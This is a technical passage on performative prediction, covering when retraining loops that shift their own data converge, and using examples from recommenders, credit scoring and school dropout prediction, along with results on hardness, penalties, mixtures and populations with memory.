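A finite β prevents a similar jump in the gradient. The second counterexample uses a loss with a kink, where the gradient jumps, plus a quadratic penalty that makes it strongly convex. If the kinked part has enough weight, retraining alternates between θ = 2 and θ = −1/(2L). With L = 0.01, the second value is −50, so here a less responsive population produces wider swings.

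The third counterexample keeps the loss well behaved but lets L reach γ/β. It uses squared error and the outcome 1 + Lθ. This is the watch-time loop with s = 1 and b = L, which diverges once b reaches 1.

The theorem can also fail when decisions depend on a threshold, because the distribution map can then jump. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes US school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and direct help to those at risk. In an extreme version of this example, all students are alike, and the school helps them if their predicted risk of dropping out is at least 50%. Help always works, and students without it always drop out. If the model predicts a risk of 1, everyone gets help and stays, so the next model predicts 0. The help then stops and everyone drops out, so the model after that predicts 1.

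This is the original paper's example in a school setting. No finite L exists, because predictions of 0.499 and 0.5 lead to opposite outcomes. There is also no stable model. A prediction of exactly 0.5 has the lowest loss on the data it produces, but retraining would immediately replace it.

Thresholds are less of a problem when people's scores are spread out. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, consider a bank that lends to applicants whose credit score is above a cutoff. Moving the cutoff changes the decision only for people with scores between the old and new values. Suppose a loan changes the probability of default by 20 percentage points, and no score band of width 0.01 contains more than 3% of applicants. Moving the cutoff by 0.05 then affects at most 15% of applicants and shifts the data by at most 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. The sensitivity is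 therefore at most 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, measured in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. If many applicants had the same score, no such bound would hold.

The counterexamples prove that no weaker condition on these constants can guarantee convergence for every loop, though some loops that violate the condition can still converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains a credit model on 18,357 records, while applicants adjust three of their ten features to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded strongly. Only the weakest response, L = 0.01, met the theorem's condition.

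Using the same simulator, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues put the limit γ/β at about 0.01, yet they found the stable model by retraining until convergence even with L = 100. The condition can therefore be far too strict to predict how a given loop will behave. β is also hard to establish in advance. In the original simulation, Perdomo and colleagues calculated it from the models each run had visited, so it can explain a completed run but could not have certified it beforehand.

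### Gradient steps and finite samples

Repeated risk minimization assumes an exact fit to unlimited data in every round. A method that needs less computation takes a single gradient step on the current data and then redeploys the model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this method converges under a stricter limit on L, which approaches γ/(β + γ) for very small steps, but left open whether the stricter limit was necessary. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that it was unnecessary, because gradient descent with a suitable step size converges whenever L is below γ/β. Beyond that limit, it can fail for any choice of step sizes.

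Drusvyatskiy and Xiao's two numbers explain why the threshold is the same. For a small enough step size η, a gradient step on fixed data leaves a fraction q = 1 − ηγ of the error, and a unit shift in the data moves the result by at most τ = ηβ. The error therefore shrinks by a factor of

q + Lτ = 1 − η(γ − Lβ),

which is below 1 exactly when Lβ is below γ. Feedback in effect reduces the curvature from γ to γ − Lβ. With L = 0.45, β = 2, γ = 1 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.99. Halving the error may then take 69 deployments, compared with 7 for full retraining, although each update needs much less computation.

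Retraining on a finite sample adds noise. The original analysis treats the sample as a distribution slightly displaced from the true one in Wasserstein-1 distance. This approach is simple, but the sample size needed to keep the displacement small grows exponentially with the number of values in a record. For the credit data, with ten features and an outcome, halving the permitted error multiplies the required sample size by about 2¹¹, or 2,048. The proof also requires ρ to be below one half.

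Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the noise in the gradient, which is all the algorithm uses. They show that under greedy deployment, where a company releases a new model after every record, the expected squared error still falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments. Lazy deployment collects more and more records between releases. It needs more data in total but far fewer releases, and it did better in their simulations when people responded strongly to the model. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao reduce the number of releases further, so that it grows only logarithmically with the desired precision, without losing sample efficiency.

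They also explain why ordinary training algorithms work on data that keep shifting. Without constraints or added penalties, the gradient on the current data differs from the gradient on the stable model's data by at most ρ times the size of that second gradient. When ρ is 0.9, the two gradients are at most 64 degrees apart, so each step still makes some progress towards the stable model.

However, the amount of data needed to average out the noise grows as 1/(1 − ρ)², so ρ = 0.9 requires a hundred times as much as ρ = 0. Mahrous and Di Pietro find similar growth in a different problem, giving each person a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The data needed for this guarantee to hold at the stable model grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)², where L is measured in total variation. Compared with L = 0, that is about four times as much data at L = 0.5 and a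 hundred times as much at L = 0.9. A loop close to the threshold therefore settles slowly and takes much more data to measure.

### Neural networks

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not apply. But the loss is usually convex in the network's predictions. Squared error, for example, is a quadratic function of the prediction for any network. People also respond to a model's predictions rather than its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore measures the distance between two models by the root-mean-square difference between their predictions.

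They also need a stricter measure of how far the data move. With Wasserstein-1 distance, they construct a loop that alternates between two models forever, however small the sensitivity. They use the χ² divergence instead, which averages the squared relative difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to each record. Suppose this divergence is at most K times the squared distance between the models. Let M be the largest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, and γ its curvature. The last constant, C, limits how much smaller the squared distance between two models can look on the shifted population than on the original one. Retraining then contracts with factor

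√(CK) · M/γ,

provided that the set of available models is convex, meaning that the average of any two models' predictions is also available.

A neural network of fixed size generally fails this last requirement. Mofakhami and colleagues originally claimed convergence without it, but an erratum now points to a corrected theorem. The corrected result for non-convex sets covers only squared error and doubles the factor, so the original expression must be below one half. It also guarantees only that retraining comes close to a stable predictor, within a distance that depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal fit.

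The correction matters in the paper's own example. A lender rejects an applicant with probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant δ, and a rejected applicant returns with new features drawn from the population. The factor is (1 − δ)/δ for a convex set of models and 2(1 − δ)/δ for a network, so the guarantee for networks requires δ to be above two thirds. It therefore covers only lenders who reject more than two thirds of applicants, however low their predicted risk. In simulations on credit data, a network with six hidden units settled at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts.

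Measuring the change in data with the χ² divergence also rules out some mild responses. If every applicant in a finite dataset slightly lowers a reported debt, the new records may no longer match the old ones, which makes the divergence infinite even though the Wasserstein distance is tiny. The neural-network theorem thus removes a restriction on the model but severely limits how people may respond.

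### Stable and optimal models

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how this differs from a stable model. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + LθX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − L), and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2L).

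Let μ and L both be 0.2. When X = 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, but heads come up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 versus 0.188) because it makes the coin more one-sided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as distinct from learning. An optimal model in this sense is not necessarily good for people, since it may lower its loss by making them more predictable.

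Stable and optimal models cannot be arbitrarily far apart if the loss is well behaved. Suppose the loss on a record changes by at most c when the record moves by one unit, and let d be the distance between a stable and an optimal model. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher by at least (γ/2)d². On its own data, the optimal model must do at least as well as the stable model does on its own. Moving from one dataset to the other must therefore reduce the optimal model's loss by at least (γ/2)d². But that move can change the loss by at most cLd, so

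d ≤ 2cL/γ.

The bound is useful when L is small, but for larger L it can be too loose to help, even when ρ is below 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that when L lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining can converge to the model with the highest loss on its own data.

The coin can behave this way too. Set μ = 0 and L = 0.6, and let θ range from −0.5 to 0.5. A model with θ = 0.5 predicts heads with certainty when X = 1 and tails with certainty when X = −1. It is right 80% of the time, with an average squared error of 0.20. Retraining fits this 80% frequency, so the next model has θ = 0.3. The smaller θ weakens the effect, and the new model's error on the data it produces is 0.232. Retraining continues towards θ = 0, where the model predicts 50% for everyone, the coin is fair, and the error is 0.25, the highest in the range. The convergence theorem guarantees this result because the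 loop gain is 0.6. The distance bound is also 0.6 (c = 1 and γ = 2), but every model in the range is within 0.5 of the stable one, so the bound excludes none of them.

The stable model can also be the one with the lowest loss. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a trip-time forecast in which drivers avoid routes with long predicted times. The stable model predicts every trip exactly, so no other model can have a lower loss.

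A company can check whether its model is stable by collecting data while that model is deployed, refitting, and seeing whether the fit improves. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking optimality is much harder, because each alternative has to be judged on the data it would produce. The company would have to deploy the alternatives or reliably predict how people would respond to them.

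## What happens when a model strongly influences its data?

When the loop gain is 1 or more, retraining may diverge or alternate forever, but a stable model can still exist. In the watch-time loop with b = 1.1, retraining moves away from the fixed point at −20 minutes, but anyone who knows s and b can calculate that point directly. More generally, at least one stable model exists if the sensitivity is finite, the loss meets the earlier conditions and the parameters have fixed limits. The reason is the same as why a line drawn from one side of a square to the opposite side must touch the diagonal. A company might therefore hope to find a stable model by a method other than retraining.

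### Why finding a stable model is hard

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that this problem is PPAD-hard in general once ρ exceeds 1 by a small margin. This means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems whose solutions exist but are hard to find, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. Computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

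The proof hides a hard problem inside a retraining loop. Let T be a continuous map whose fixed point is hard to find. Choose a loss for which the best fit is simply the average of the data, and let the population respond to a model θ with data whose average is

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

Retraining leaves θ unchanged exactly when T(θ) = θ, so finding a stable model means finding the fixed point of T. If T has incremental gain K, the loop gain ρ is at most 1 − λ + λK, and a small λ brings this bound arbitrarily close to 1. But a small λ also makes every model look nearly stable, because θ − g(θ) is only λ times θ − T(θ). The margin above 1 therefore depends on the tolerated error ε. The problem is already hard for loops with ρ no larger than about 1 + 68ε, which is 1.07 for ε = 0.001.

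The result holds even for squared error and an affine response (a constant plus a linear term), provided that each parameter must lie between 0 and 1. Without those limits, a company that knew the response could solve a system of linear equations. With them, it must also work out whether each parameter ends up at 0, at 1 or in between, which gives about 3.5 billion combinations for 20 parameters.

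Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound that does not depend on any conjecture about PPAD. If a method learns about the loop only by deploying and refitting models, the number of rounds it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

At the threshold, some methods work better than plain retraining. One is Halpern iteration, which blends each retrained model with the first model and gradually reduces the first model's weight. In the watch-time loop with s = 2 and b = −1, plain retraining from 0 alternates between 2 and 0, while Halpern iteration from 0 gives 1, 0.67, 1, 0.8, 1 and 0.86, and approaches the fixed point at 1. For ρ up to 1, the number of rounds it needs grows only in proportion to 1/ε. A different algorithm still works quickly when ρ exceeds 1 by an amount on the order of ε⁴.

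These are worst-case results, so a stable model may still be easy to find for a particular recommender. But they rule out an efficient general method for loops in which the model strongly influences its data, unless the method relies on more assumptions about how people respond or guarantees only a weaker kind of stability.

### Lowering the gain with a penalty

Hardt assumes more about the response. In his model, the average outcome for an item is s + b·f(t), where f(t) is the deployed prediction for that item. The stable signal s varies between items and, to begin with, b does not. The company minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. For an item with average outcome m, the best prediction p minimizes

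(p − m)² + δp².

Setting the slope 2(p − m) + 2δp to zero gives p = m/(1 + δ). Since m = s + b·f(t), the update is

f(t+1) = (s + b·f(t)) / (1 + δ).

The penalized loop's fixed point is s/(1 + δ − b), and each round multiplies the distance from that point by b/(1 + δ). The loop therefore converges from every starting model exactly when |b| is below 1 + δ. The penalty leaves the response block's gain at |b| but lowers the training block's gain from 1 to 1/(1 + δ). A company that knows an upper limit on |b| can guarantee convergence by choosing a large enough δ, however high that limit is.

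The model may also change how often each item appears in the data, by any amount, as long as no item disappears. These changes don't affect the update, because the best prediction for an item depends only on that item's average outcome. But in the contraction theorem, every shift in the data counts towards the sensitivity. Frequency changes are harmless only if the model can fit each item's average. A simpler model that has to compromise between items would change when their frequencies changed.

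If s = 2 minutes and b = 1.5, predictions that start from zero without a penalty go to 2, 5, 9.5, 16.25 and keep growing. With a penalty of δ = 1, they go to 1, 1.75, 2.31, 2.73 and so on, approaching 4, and the value they approach depends on the penalty.

| Penalty δ | Gap multiplied each round by | Prediction settles at (minutes) | Visitors then watch for (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 20 | 32 |
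| 1 | 0.75 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

With δ = 1, the platform predicts 4 minutes but visitors watch for 8, and more retraining will not close the gap. As the penalty δ grows, viewing time approaches the 2 minutes of the stable signal, because the predictions become too small to affect it much.

Without a penalty, the stable model is at s/(1 − b) = −4. It is consistent with its own data, since 2 + 1.5 × (−4) = −4, but nobody can watch a clip for −4 minutes. If all clips had b = 1.5, this model would also rank them in reverse, with the largest stable signal last. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a stronger penalty can remove meaningful equilibria, but no platform would want the equilibrium it removes here.

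The penalty also makes the first model's effect fade, even if s and b change from round to round, as long as |b| stays below some fixed limit less than 1 + δ. Without the penalty, the predictions in this example grow in proportion to x(0) + 2s, where x(0) is the first prediction, so the ranking permanently reflects the first model's errors as well as the signal.

### Keeping only the direction

A platform that only ranks clips can discard the overall size of its predictions. In Hardt's normalized version, the company divides all predictions by their root-mean-square size before deploying them, so the deployed predictions z(t) always have size 1. Write the stable signal as a·u, where u has size 1 and a is the signal's strength. Then

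f(t+1) = a·u + b·z(t),

and dividing f(t+1) by its size gives z(t+1).

The predictions for all items form a vector z(t) with one coordinate per item. Let φ be the angle between z(t) and the signal u. At 0° the predictions are proportional to the signal, and at 90° they have no component along it. The proof is about how φ changes over one round when b ≥ 0.

1. The arrow z(t) has a component cos φ along u and a component sin φ at right angles to it. The new arrow f(t+1) therefore has components a + b cos φ and b sin φ. Let r be its length.
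2. If φ′ is the new angle, the half-angle formula gives tan(φ′/2) = b sin φ / (r + a + b cos φ).
3. Since r² = (b + a cos φ)² + (a sin φ)², r is at least b + a cos φ.
4. The denominator in step 2 is therefore at least (a + b)(1 + cos φ), and sin φ / (1 + cos φ) is tan(φ/2).

Together these give

tan(φ′/2) ≤ b/(a + b) · tan(φ/2).

The factor b/(a + b) is below 1 for every positive a, so the deployed predictions converge to the direction of the signal unless they start exactly opposite to it. The size of f(t+1) approaches a + b, and dividing by it shrinks small sideways errors by a factor of a + b, so the loop gain near the signal is b × 1/(a + b).

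Hardt gives the example of a click that is 90% due to the item's position and 10% due to its quality. With a = 1 and b = 9, the factor is 0.9. Suppose two clips have signals in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8, and the first model reverses them to 0.8 and 0.6. The platform shows the clips in the wrong order for six more rounds and in the right order from the seventh. A model that starts 90° from the signal needs up to 24 rounds to come within 10° of it. If position mattered 99 times as much as quality, the model could need 243 rounds.

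### What the direction is worth

Recovering the direction gives a platform the order of the items and the ratios between them, but not the viewing times, which the penalized loop gets wrong by a factor of 1 + δ. The ranking may also be bad, because the stable signal could be the pull of a misleading title rather than quality, and the loop would converge to either one just as reliably.

A penalty does not always prevent the wrong rankings that arise when b differs between items. Suppose one clip has s = 2 and b = 1.5, and another has s = 3 and b = 0.5. With δ = 1, the predictions settle at 4 and 2, so the clip with the weaker signal ranks higher. With δ = 3, they settle at 0.80 and 0.86, which is the correct order, as it is for any δ above 2.5 in this example. A larger penalty reduces the distortion from unequal feedback but makes the predictions less accurate. At δ = 3, they are a quarter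 of the actual viewing times.

Normalization has a similar weakness. Hardt extends the angle bound to feedback that amplifies some patterns of prediction more than others. If b is the feedback along the signal and M is the largest amplification at right angles to it, the model converges to the signal only if M is below a + b. Suppose a = 1, b = 2, and people respond to some other pattern, such as sensational thumbnails, with a factor of 4. Then M/(a + b) is 4/3. A model that starts with even a slight trace of that pattern settles at an angle of 60° to the signal instead of converging to it.

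The affine assumption still allows the outcome itself to respond nonlinearly. Hardt shows that the update without a penalty also describes click prediction if the log-odds of a click equal s + b·f and the company trains with the usual log loss. Suppose s = 0.1, so that the signal alone gives a click probability of 52.5%. With b = 1.5, the log-odds reach 11.3 by the tenth round and the click probability exceeds 99.99%. The probability is bounded and converges, even though the loop greatly amplifies a slight preference.

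The penalty works only if people respond in proportion to the size of a prediction (or of its log-odds), as the assumption requires. If a platform instead sorts clips by predicted viewing time, halving every prediction leaves the order unchanged, so visitors see the same page. The penalty then shrinks the predictions without weakening the model's influence.

Even with a penalty, a promotion threshold can give the loop two resting points, as in the earlier promotion example. Suppose two clips each have a stable signal of 2 minutes, and the platform promotes a clip when its prediction is at least 3, which adds 6 minutes of viewing. With δ = 1, the prediction for an unpromoted clip settles at 2/2 = 1 and the prediction for a promoted one at (2 + 6)/2 = 4. Two clips with the same stable signal can therefore stay at 1 and 4. The penalty keeps this loop bounded, but the stable signal no longer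 determines the ranking.

### Errors that vanish or spread

Hardt's equations describe average outcomes, but the spread around the average can feed back too. In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) treat the loop as a rule that turns one probability distribution into the next, and follow the distribution of the model's errors. Their main theorem assumes that in every round the density of the errors fits under a fixed curve narrowed by a factor ψ(t) and made taller to keep its area the same. If ψ(t) grows without limit, the errors gather into a point mass at zero. If ψ(t) shrinks to zero, they spread out until any finite range contains almost none of them.

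The simulations retrain linear regression models on two synthetic datasets of 2,000 records each. At each step, with a probability called usage, they replace a record's outcome with a random draw centred on the model's prediction. The variance of the draw is a chosen multiple of the model's current squared error. The paper calls this multiple "adherence", although users follow the predictions most closely when it is zero. With usage 1, the errors approached a point mass when the multiple was 0 and spread out when it was 3. With usage 0.1 and a multiple of 0.9, the distribution of errors hardly changed.

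A rough calculation explains all three results in the version where original records keep arriving. Let p be the usage, k the multiple, V the current variance of the errors and V₀ their variance on original records. The next variance is about

pk·V + (1 − p)·V₀.

This has the same form as the watch-time equation, with (1 − p)V₀ as the stable signal and pk as the feedback coefficient. The variance triples each round when p = 1 and k = 3, and drops to zero when p = 1 and k = 0. It can also settle between these extremes, at 99% of V₀ when p = 0.1 and k = 0.9, or at half of V₀ when p = 0.5 and k = 0. Veprikov and colleagues found that the standard deviation either fell or rose for almost every combination they tried. This shows the direction of change, but not that the errors would eventually vanish or spread without limit.

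The error distribution collapses to a point mass at zero here because the recorded outcomes have become copies of the predictions, though a company's accuracy dashboard might make this look like success. The theorem also cannot serve as a certificate in its present form, because it relies on a condition on the error distribution in every future round, and a certificate would have to establish that condition in advance. The paper leaves constructing the bounding curve to future work.

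### Mixtures of models

Another approach accepts a weaker kind of stability. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) let the company choose at random among several models. Each model produces its own data, and the company pools the results. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data than the models that produced it. A stable model also counts as a stable mixture, but stable mixtures can exist even when no single model is stable.

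The school example from the previous section is such a case. Students there get help and graduate if their predicted risk is at least 50%, and otherwise drop out. Suppose the school retrains on all its records so far instead of the latest year's data, so that each prediction is the average dropout rate to date. Starting from 0, the predictions are

0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, …

The models' predictions approach 0.5, and a random choice among all the models comes closer and closer to being stable. About half the students in the pooled data drop out, so the best single prediction is close to 0.5, which nearly all the models already predict.

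Farina and Perdomo prove that this works for any distribution map, including those with jumps. Their proof uses regret, the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. The regret of a no-regret algorithm grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. A population that responds to the model is at worst such an opponent, so the guarantee holds however strongly people respond.

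Over the observed records, the deployed models' average loss was at most regret/T above that of any single alternative. A stable mixture is defined by expected losses, but each record is a fresh draw from the distribution that the current model produces, so the differences between observed and expected losses average to zero. A uniform random choice among the T models is therefore stable, in expectation, to within regret/T.

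Ordinary methods have low enough regret. If the loss is strongly convex, retraining on all past data gives an error of at most (G²/2γ)(1 + log T)/T after T deployments, where G is the largest slope of the loss and γ is its curvature. With G = γ = 1, this bound falls to 0.01 after 342 deployments. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, gradient descent gives an error of at most 1.5·GD/√T, where D is the width of the parameter range. With GD = 1, this bound falls to 0.01 after 22,500 deployments.

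Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release only a few dozen models a year. At 36 a year, 22,500 deployments would take 625 years. Their September paper reduces the number of deployments needed to roughly d·log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted error.

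The faster method starts from the fact that, for any single rival model, some mixture does at least as well as the rival on the data the mixture produces, because the mixture can simply use the rival all the time. If the loss is convex, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that a single mixture does as well as every rival on the data it produces, to within any chosen margin.

To find it, the algorithm deploys a model from the middle of the remaining parameter range and measures the average slope of the loss on the resulting data. It then discards the uphill side of the range and repeats. Once the remaining range is small enough, no other model can improve substantially on all of the deployed models at once. The company can then compute, without any further deployments, how often to use each model.

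For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, d·log(1/ε) is 46 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, so the search would take a platform a year or two. A model with a million parameters would need 4.6 million deployments. At that size, gradient descent's 22,500 is smaller, because it depends on d only through G and D. Farina and Perdomo prove that for errors below about 1/d, no algorithm can do substantially better than d·log(1/ε) on every loop.

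Both methods also need a loss that is convex in the parameters, which rules out most neural networks. Without convexity, the guarantee can fail. In one counterexample, the data always equal the prediction, but the loss is lowest for predictions far from the data. For every mixture, some alternative then has a loss at least 0.25 lower.

For well-behaved losses with ρ at most 1, the company can deploy a single model instead of continuing to randomize. Averaging the parameters across the mixture that the faster algorithm finds gives a model that is stable to within the same error. This works even at ρ = 1, and the number of deployments needed does not grow as ρ approaches 1, whereas ordinary retraining gets slower and slower.

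When ρ is larger, the guarantee applies to the average over the mixture, not to any one person's experience. Farina and Perdomo note that students respond to the prediction of the one model the school draws, not to the mixture. In the school example, students get help and graduate if the drawn model predicts 0.5, but get no help and drop out if it predicts 0.43. Both predictions put the risk at about 50%, although the outcome was certain in each case once the school had drawn a model. The loop doesn't settle either, because the school keeps alternating between giving help one year and withholding it the next as it retrains.

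The school could instead predict exactly 0.5 every year. Everyone would get help and nobody would drop out. The squared error would be 0.25, which the mixture's error also approaches, but half of the students drop out under the mixture. The constant prediction is not stable, because retraining on the resulting data would change the prediction to 0. The school would therefore choose the mixture if it judged models only by stability, and would have almost no reason to prefer either if it judged them only by squared error.

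## What changes when users have memory or several models share the data?

Users' habits persist after the model that formed them is replaced, and several companies often train on data from the same people. Most of the convergence results so far assume instead that people react only to the current model and that a single company trains on the data. A one-round contraction accounts for neither lasting habits nor shared data, but control theory has tools for each.

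### Users with habits

Suppose a platform tracks p(t), the number of minutes by which average daily viewing differs from its resting level in round t. Let m(t) be the corresponding deviation in how heavily the model promotes videos. Users keep half of their old habit and take the other half from the new model, and the company sets the new model from the latest data:

p(t+1) = 0.5·p(t) + 0.5·k·m(t+1)

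m(t+1) = g·p(t)

If the company held m at 1, viewing would eventually settle k minutes from its resting level. The response block therefore has a gain of |k|, the training block has a gain of |g|, and the loop gain is |gk|. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

p(t+1) = (0.5 + 0.5·gk)·p(t).

The product gk is negative if, for example, the company cuts promotion when viewing runs high.

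| gk | Loop gain | Factor per round without memory | Factor per round with memory | Behaviour with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | converges, but more slowly |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | diverges |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.25 | converges quickly |
| −3.5 | 3.5 | −3.5 | −1.25 | diverges |

The loop converges exactly when gk lies between −3 and 1. The small-gain theorem guarantees convergence only between −1 and 1, because gain measures the size of the feedback but not its sign. The theorem therefore cannot certify either gk = 1.5 or gk = −1.5, although the first loop diverges and the second converges within a few rounds.

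A Lyapunov function can distinguish them. This is a nonnegative function of the loop's state that is zero only at the resting point and falls along every other trajectory, like a storage function with no outside supply. Here we can use p². At gk = −1.5, each round multiplies p² by (−0.25)² = 0.0625, which proves convergence. The proof still works if the company knows only that gk lies between −2.5 and 0.5. Each round then multiplies p by a factor between −0.75 and 0.75, so p² falls by at least 43.75% a round, even if gk changes between rounds.

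But the company has to know something about the users' memory. Slow habits steady the loop the way the traffic app did by moving its forecast only part of the way each round. If users kept 10% of their old habit instead of half, the factor at gk = −1.5 would be 0.1 + 0.9 × (−1.5) = −1.25, and the loop would diverge.

### Populations that carry a state

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extended the theory of repeated retraining to populations with memory. It replaces the distribution map D(θ) with a transition map, which gives the new data distribution from the previous one and the deployed model. Retraining settles at a stable pair of model and distribution, where deploying the model no longer changes the distribution and the model is the best fit to it.

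Their theorem assumes that a unit change in either the old distribution or the model moves the new distribution by at most ε. With β and γ as before (the sensitivity of the loss gradient to the data, and the curvature of the loss), retraining converges if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

Without memory, ε below γ/β would be enough. Brown and colleagues show by example that the stricter limit is necessary. In their example, each outcome is 1 plus ε times the sum of the previous outcome and the model's prediction, and each retrained model predicts the latest outcome. With ε = 0.6, each outcome is 1 plus 1.2 times the last, so outcomes grow without limit, even though the memoryless condition would allow any ε below 1.

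The loop gain explains the difference. If the company holds the prediction fixed and waits, a change of 1 in the prediction moves the outcome by 0.6, then by another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In general, the response block's gain is ε/(1 − ε), and requiring this gain times β/γ to be below 1 gives exactly the condition of Brown and colleagues.

Their single constant can be wasteful, though. Suppose that each round a fraction δ of the data comes from D(θ) and the rest stays as it was. If δ = 0.2, then ε is at least 0.8, and the theorem does not apply, since β is never smaller than γ in their setup. Counting memory and response separately solves this. If the data in two runs of the loop are a distance W apart, the next models differ by at most (β/γ)W, so the next data differ by at most

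(1 − δ)W + δL(β/γ)W = (1 − δ(1 − ρ))W,

where ρ = Lβ/γ is the memoryless loop gain. This kind of memory leaves the threshold at ρ = 1 and only slows the loop down. With ρ = 0.6 and δ = 0.2, halving the error can take 9 rounds instead of 2.

In another of their examples, several groups learn about new models at different speeds, so one group responds to the current model, the next to the previous one, and so on. Their general theorem does not cover this case, but they prove separately that ρ below 1 is enough. This result also follows from the small-gain theorem, because averaging delayed responses does not raise the gain.

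One simulation used three such groups of loan applicants, with credit data from the original work on performative prediction. Retraining every round always reached the stable pair sooner than waiting for all three groups to catch up, but waiting needed fewer training runs at moderate response strengths. Over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed one. This gap, which a convergence certificate would not have shown, then closed.

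Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they see "no clear way to verify in practice" their assumption that a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive the map is.

Data can also change for reasons unrelated to any model. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026), each round's data mix the population's response to the model with an outside distribution that may drift. If 40% of the data always come from outside, the response gain falls by 40%, and a loop gain of 1.2 becomes 0.72. The outside distribution acts as a disturbance, and the stable model moves with it, so the paper measures a learner against the stable model as it changes.

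The no-regret guarantee of Farina and Perdomo holds no matter how the data depend on past models. But it compares the company's models with a fixed alternative on the data collected while the company's models were deployed. If the alternative had been deployed instead, users would have formed different habits and produced different data, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

### How fast may the model change?

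A company usually cares about how a model performs once people have got used to it, but it has to train on data from people who are still adjusting. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error this causes. In its framework, each person has a state, such as an opinion, that depends on its previous value, the company's current decision *u* and a fixed personal trait. The paper assumes that under any fixed decision, the distance between two possible states of the same person shrinks each round to at most a fraction *a* of what it was, and that the settled state moves by at most *H* per unit change in the decision.

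Let V(t) be their upper bound on the Wasserstein-1 distance between the current population and the one that would eventually result from the current decision. Then

V(t) ≤ a·V(t−1) + a·H·‖u(t) − u(t−1)‖.

Changing the decision moves the target by at most H times the size of the change. One round of adjustment then multiplies the whole gap between the population and its target by a. If a = 0.9, H = 2 and the decision moves by 0.1 every round, the population can lag up to 1.8 behind its target. Moving the decision by 0.01 per round lowers this maximum to 0.18. With a = 0.5, the lag would be at most 0.2 even if the decision moved by 0.1 per round.

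Their algorithm therefore takes small gradient steps. Each step combines the usual gradient on current data with a second term that accounts for how the decision will move people. To compute this term, the company needs an estimate of the settled population's sensitivity. Over T rounds, the average squared slope of the long-run objective falls in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. This is the standard rate for nonconvex problems with fixed data, so the population's memory does not worsen the rate, although it reduces the permitted step size. When memory limits the step size, raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 with everything else fixed makes the largest permitted step about 8.5 times smaller.

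The anticipation term also changes the algorithm's target from a stable model, as in ordinary retraining, to a decision that performs well partly because of how it affects people. In one of the paper's examples, a political party adjusts its ideology to match a population whose opinions shift in response. The party's success is little indication of whether the voters are better off.

Very slow updates also have a drawback, because the best decision may drift over time. Lauand and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Online Feedback Optimization for Constrained Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, study a controller for systems such as power grids whose users respond to prices. They assume a response without memory and a loop gain below 1. In their error bound, the part due to randomness grows with the step size, but the part due to drift grows as the step size shrinks. A retraining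 schedule has to balance these two sources of error, and the best speed depends on how fast tastes change on their own.

### Stability of whole distributions

The inequality from He and colleagues resembles input-to-state stability, with the change in the decision as the disturbance. Pascual and Martínez (2026) define this property for distributions in general in *Input-to-State Stability of Gradient Flows in Distributional Space*. The influence of the starting distribution must die out, and the distribution must stay near the undisturbed system's equilibria, within a distance that depends on the largest disturbance. They use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is based on the average squared distance that probability mass must move, so long moves count for more.

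The choice of distance affects which populations count as close to the target. Suppose the target is a population that watches for about 10 minutes, and compare one that watches for about 9 minutes with one that watches for about 2. If the distributions are too narrow to overlap, a measure that compares only their heights at each point puts both populations equally far from the target. The Wasserstein distance to the target is much smaller for the 9-minute population.

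They also give a Lyapunov test. It is enough to find a function of the distribution that grows and shrinks with the distance to the resting points, and that falls whenever this distance is large compared with the disturbance. They apply this to a swarm of robots, and treat the error from having a finite number of robots as one disturbance. Training on a finite sample introduces a similar error.

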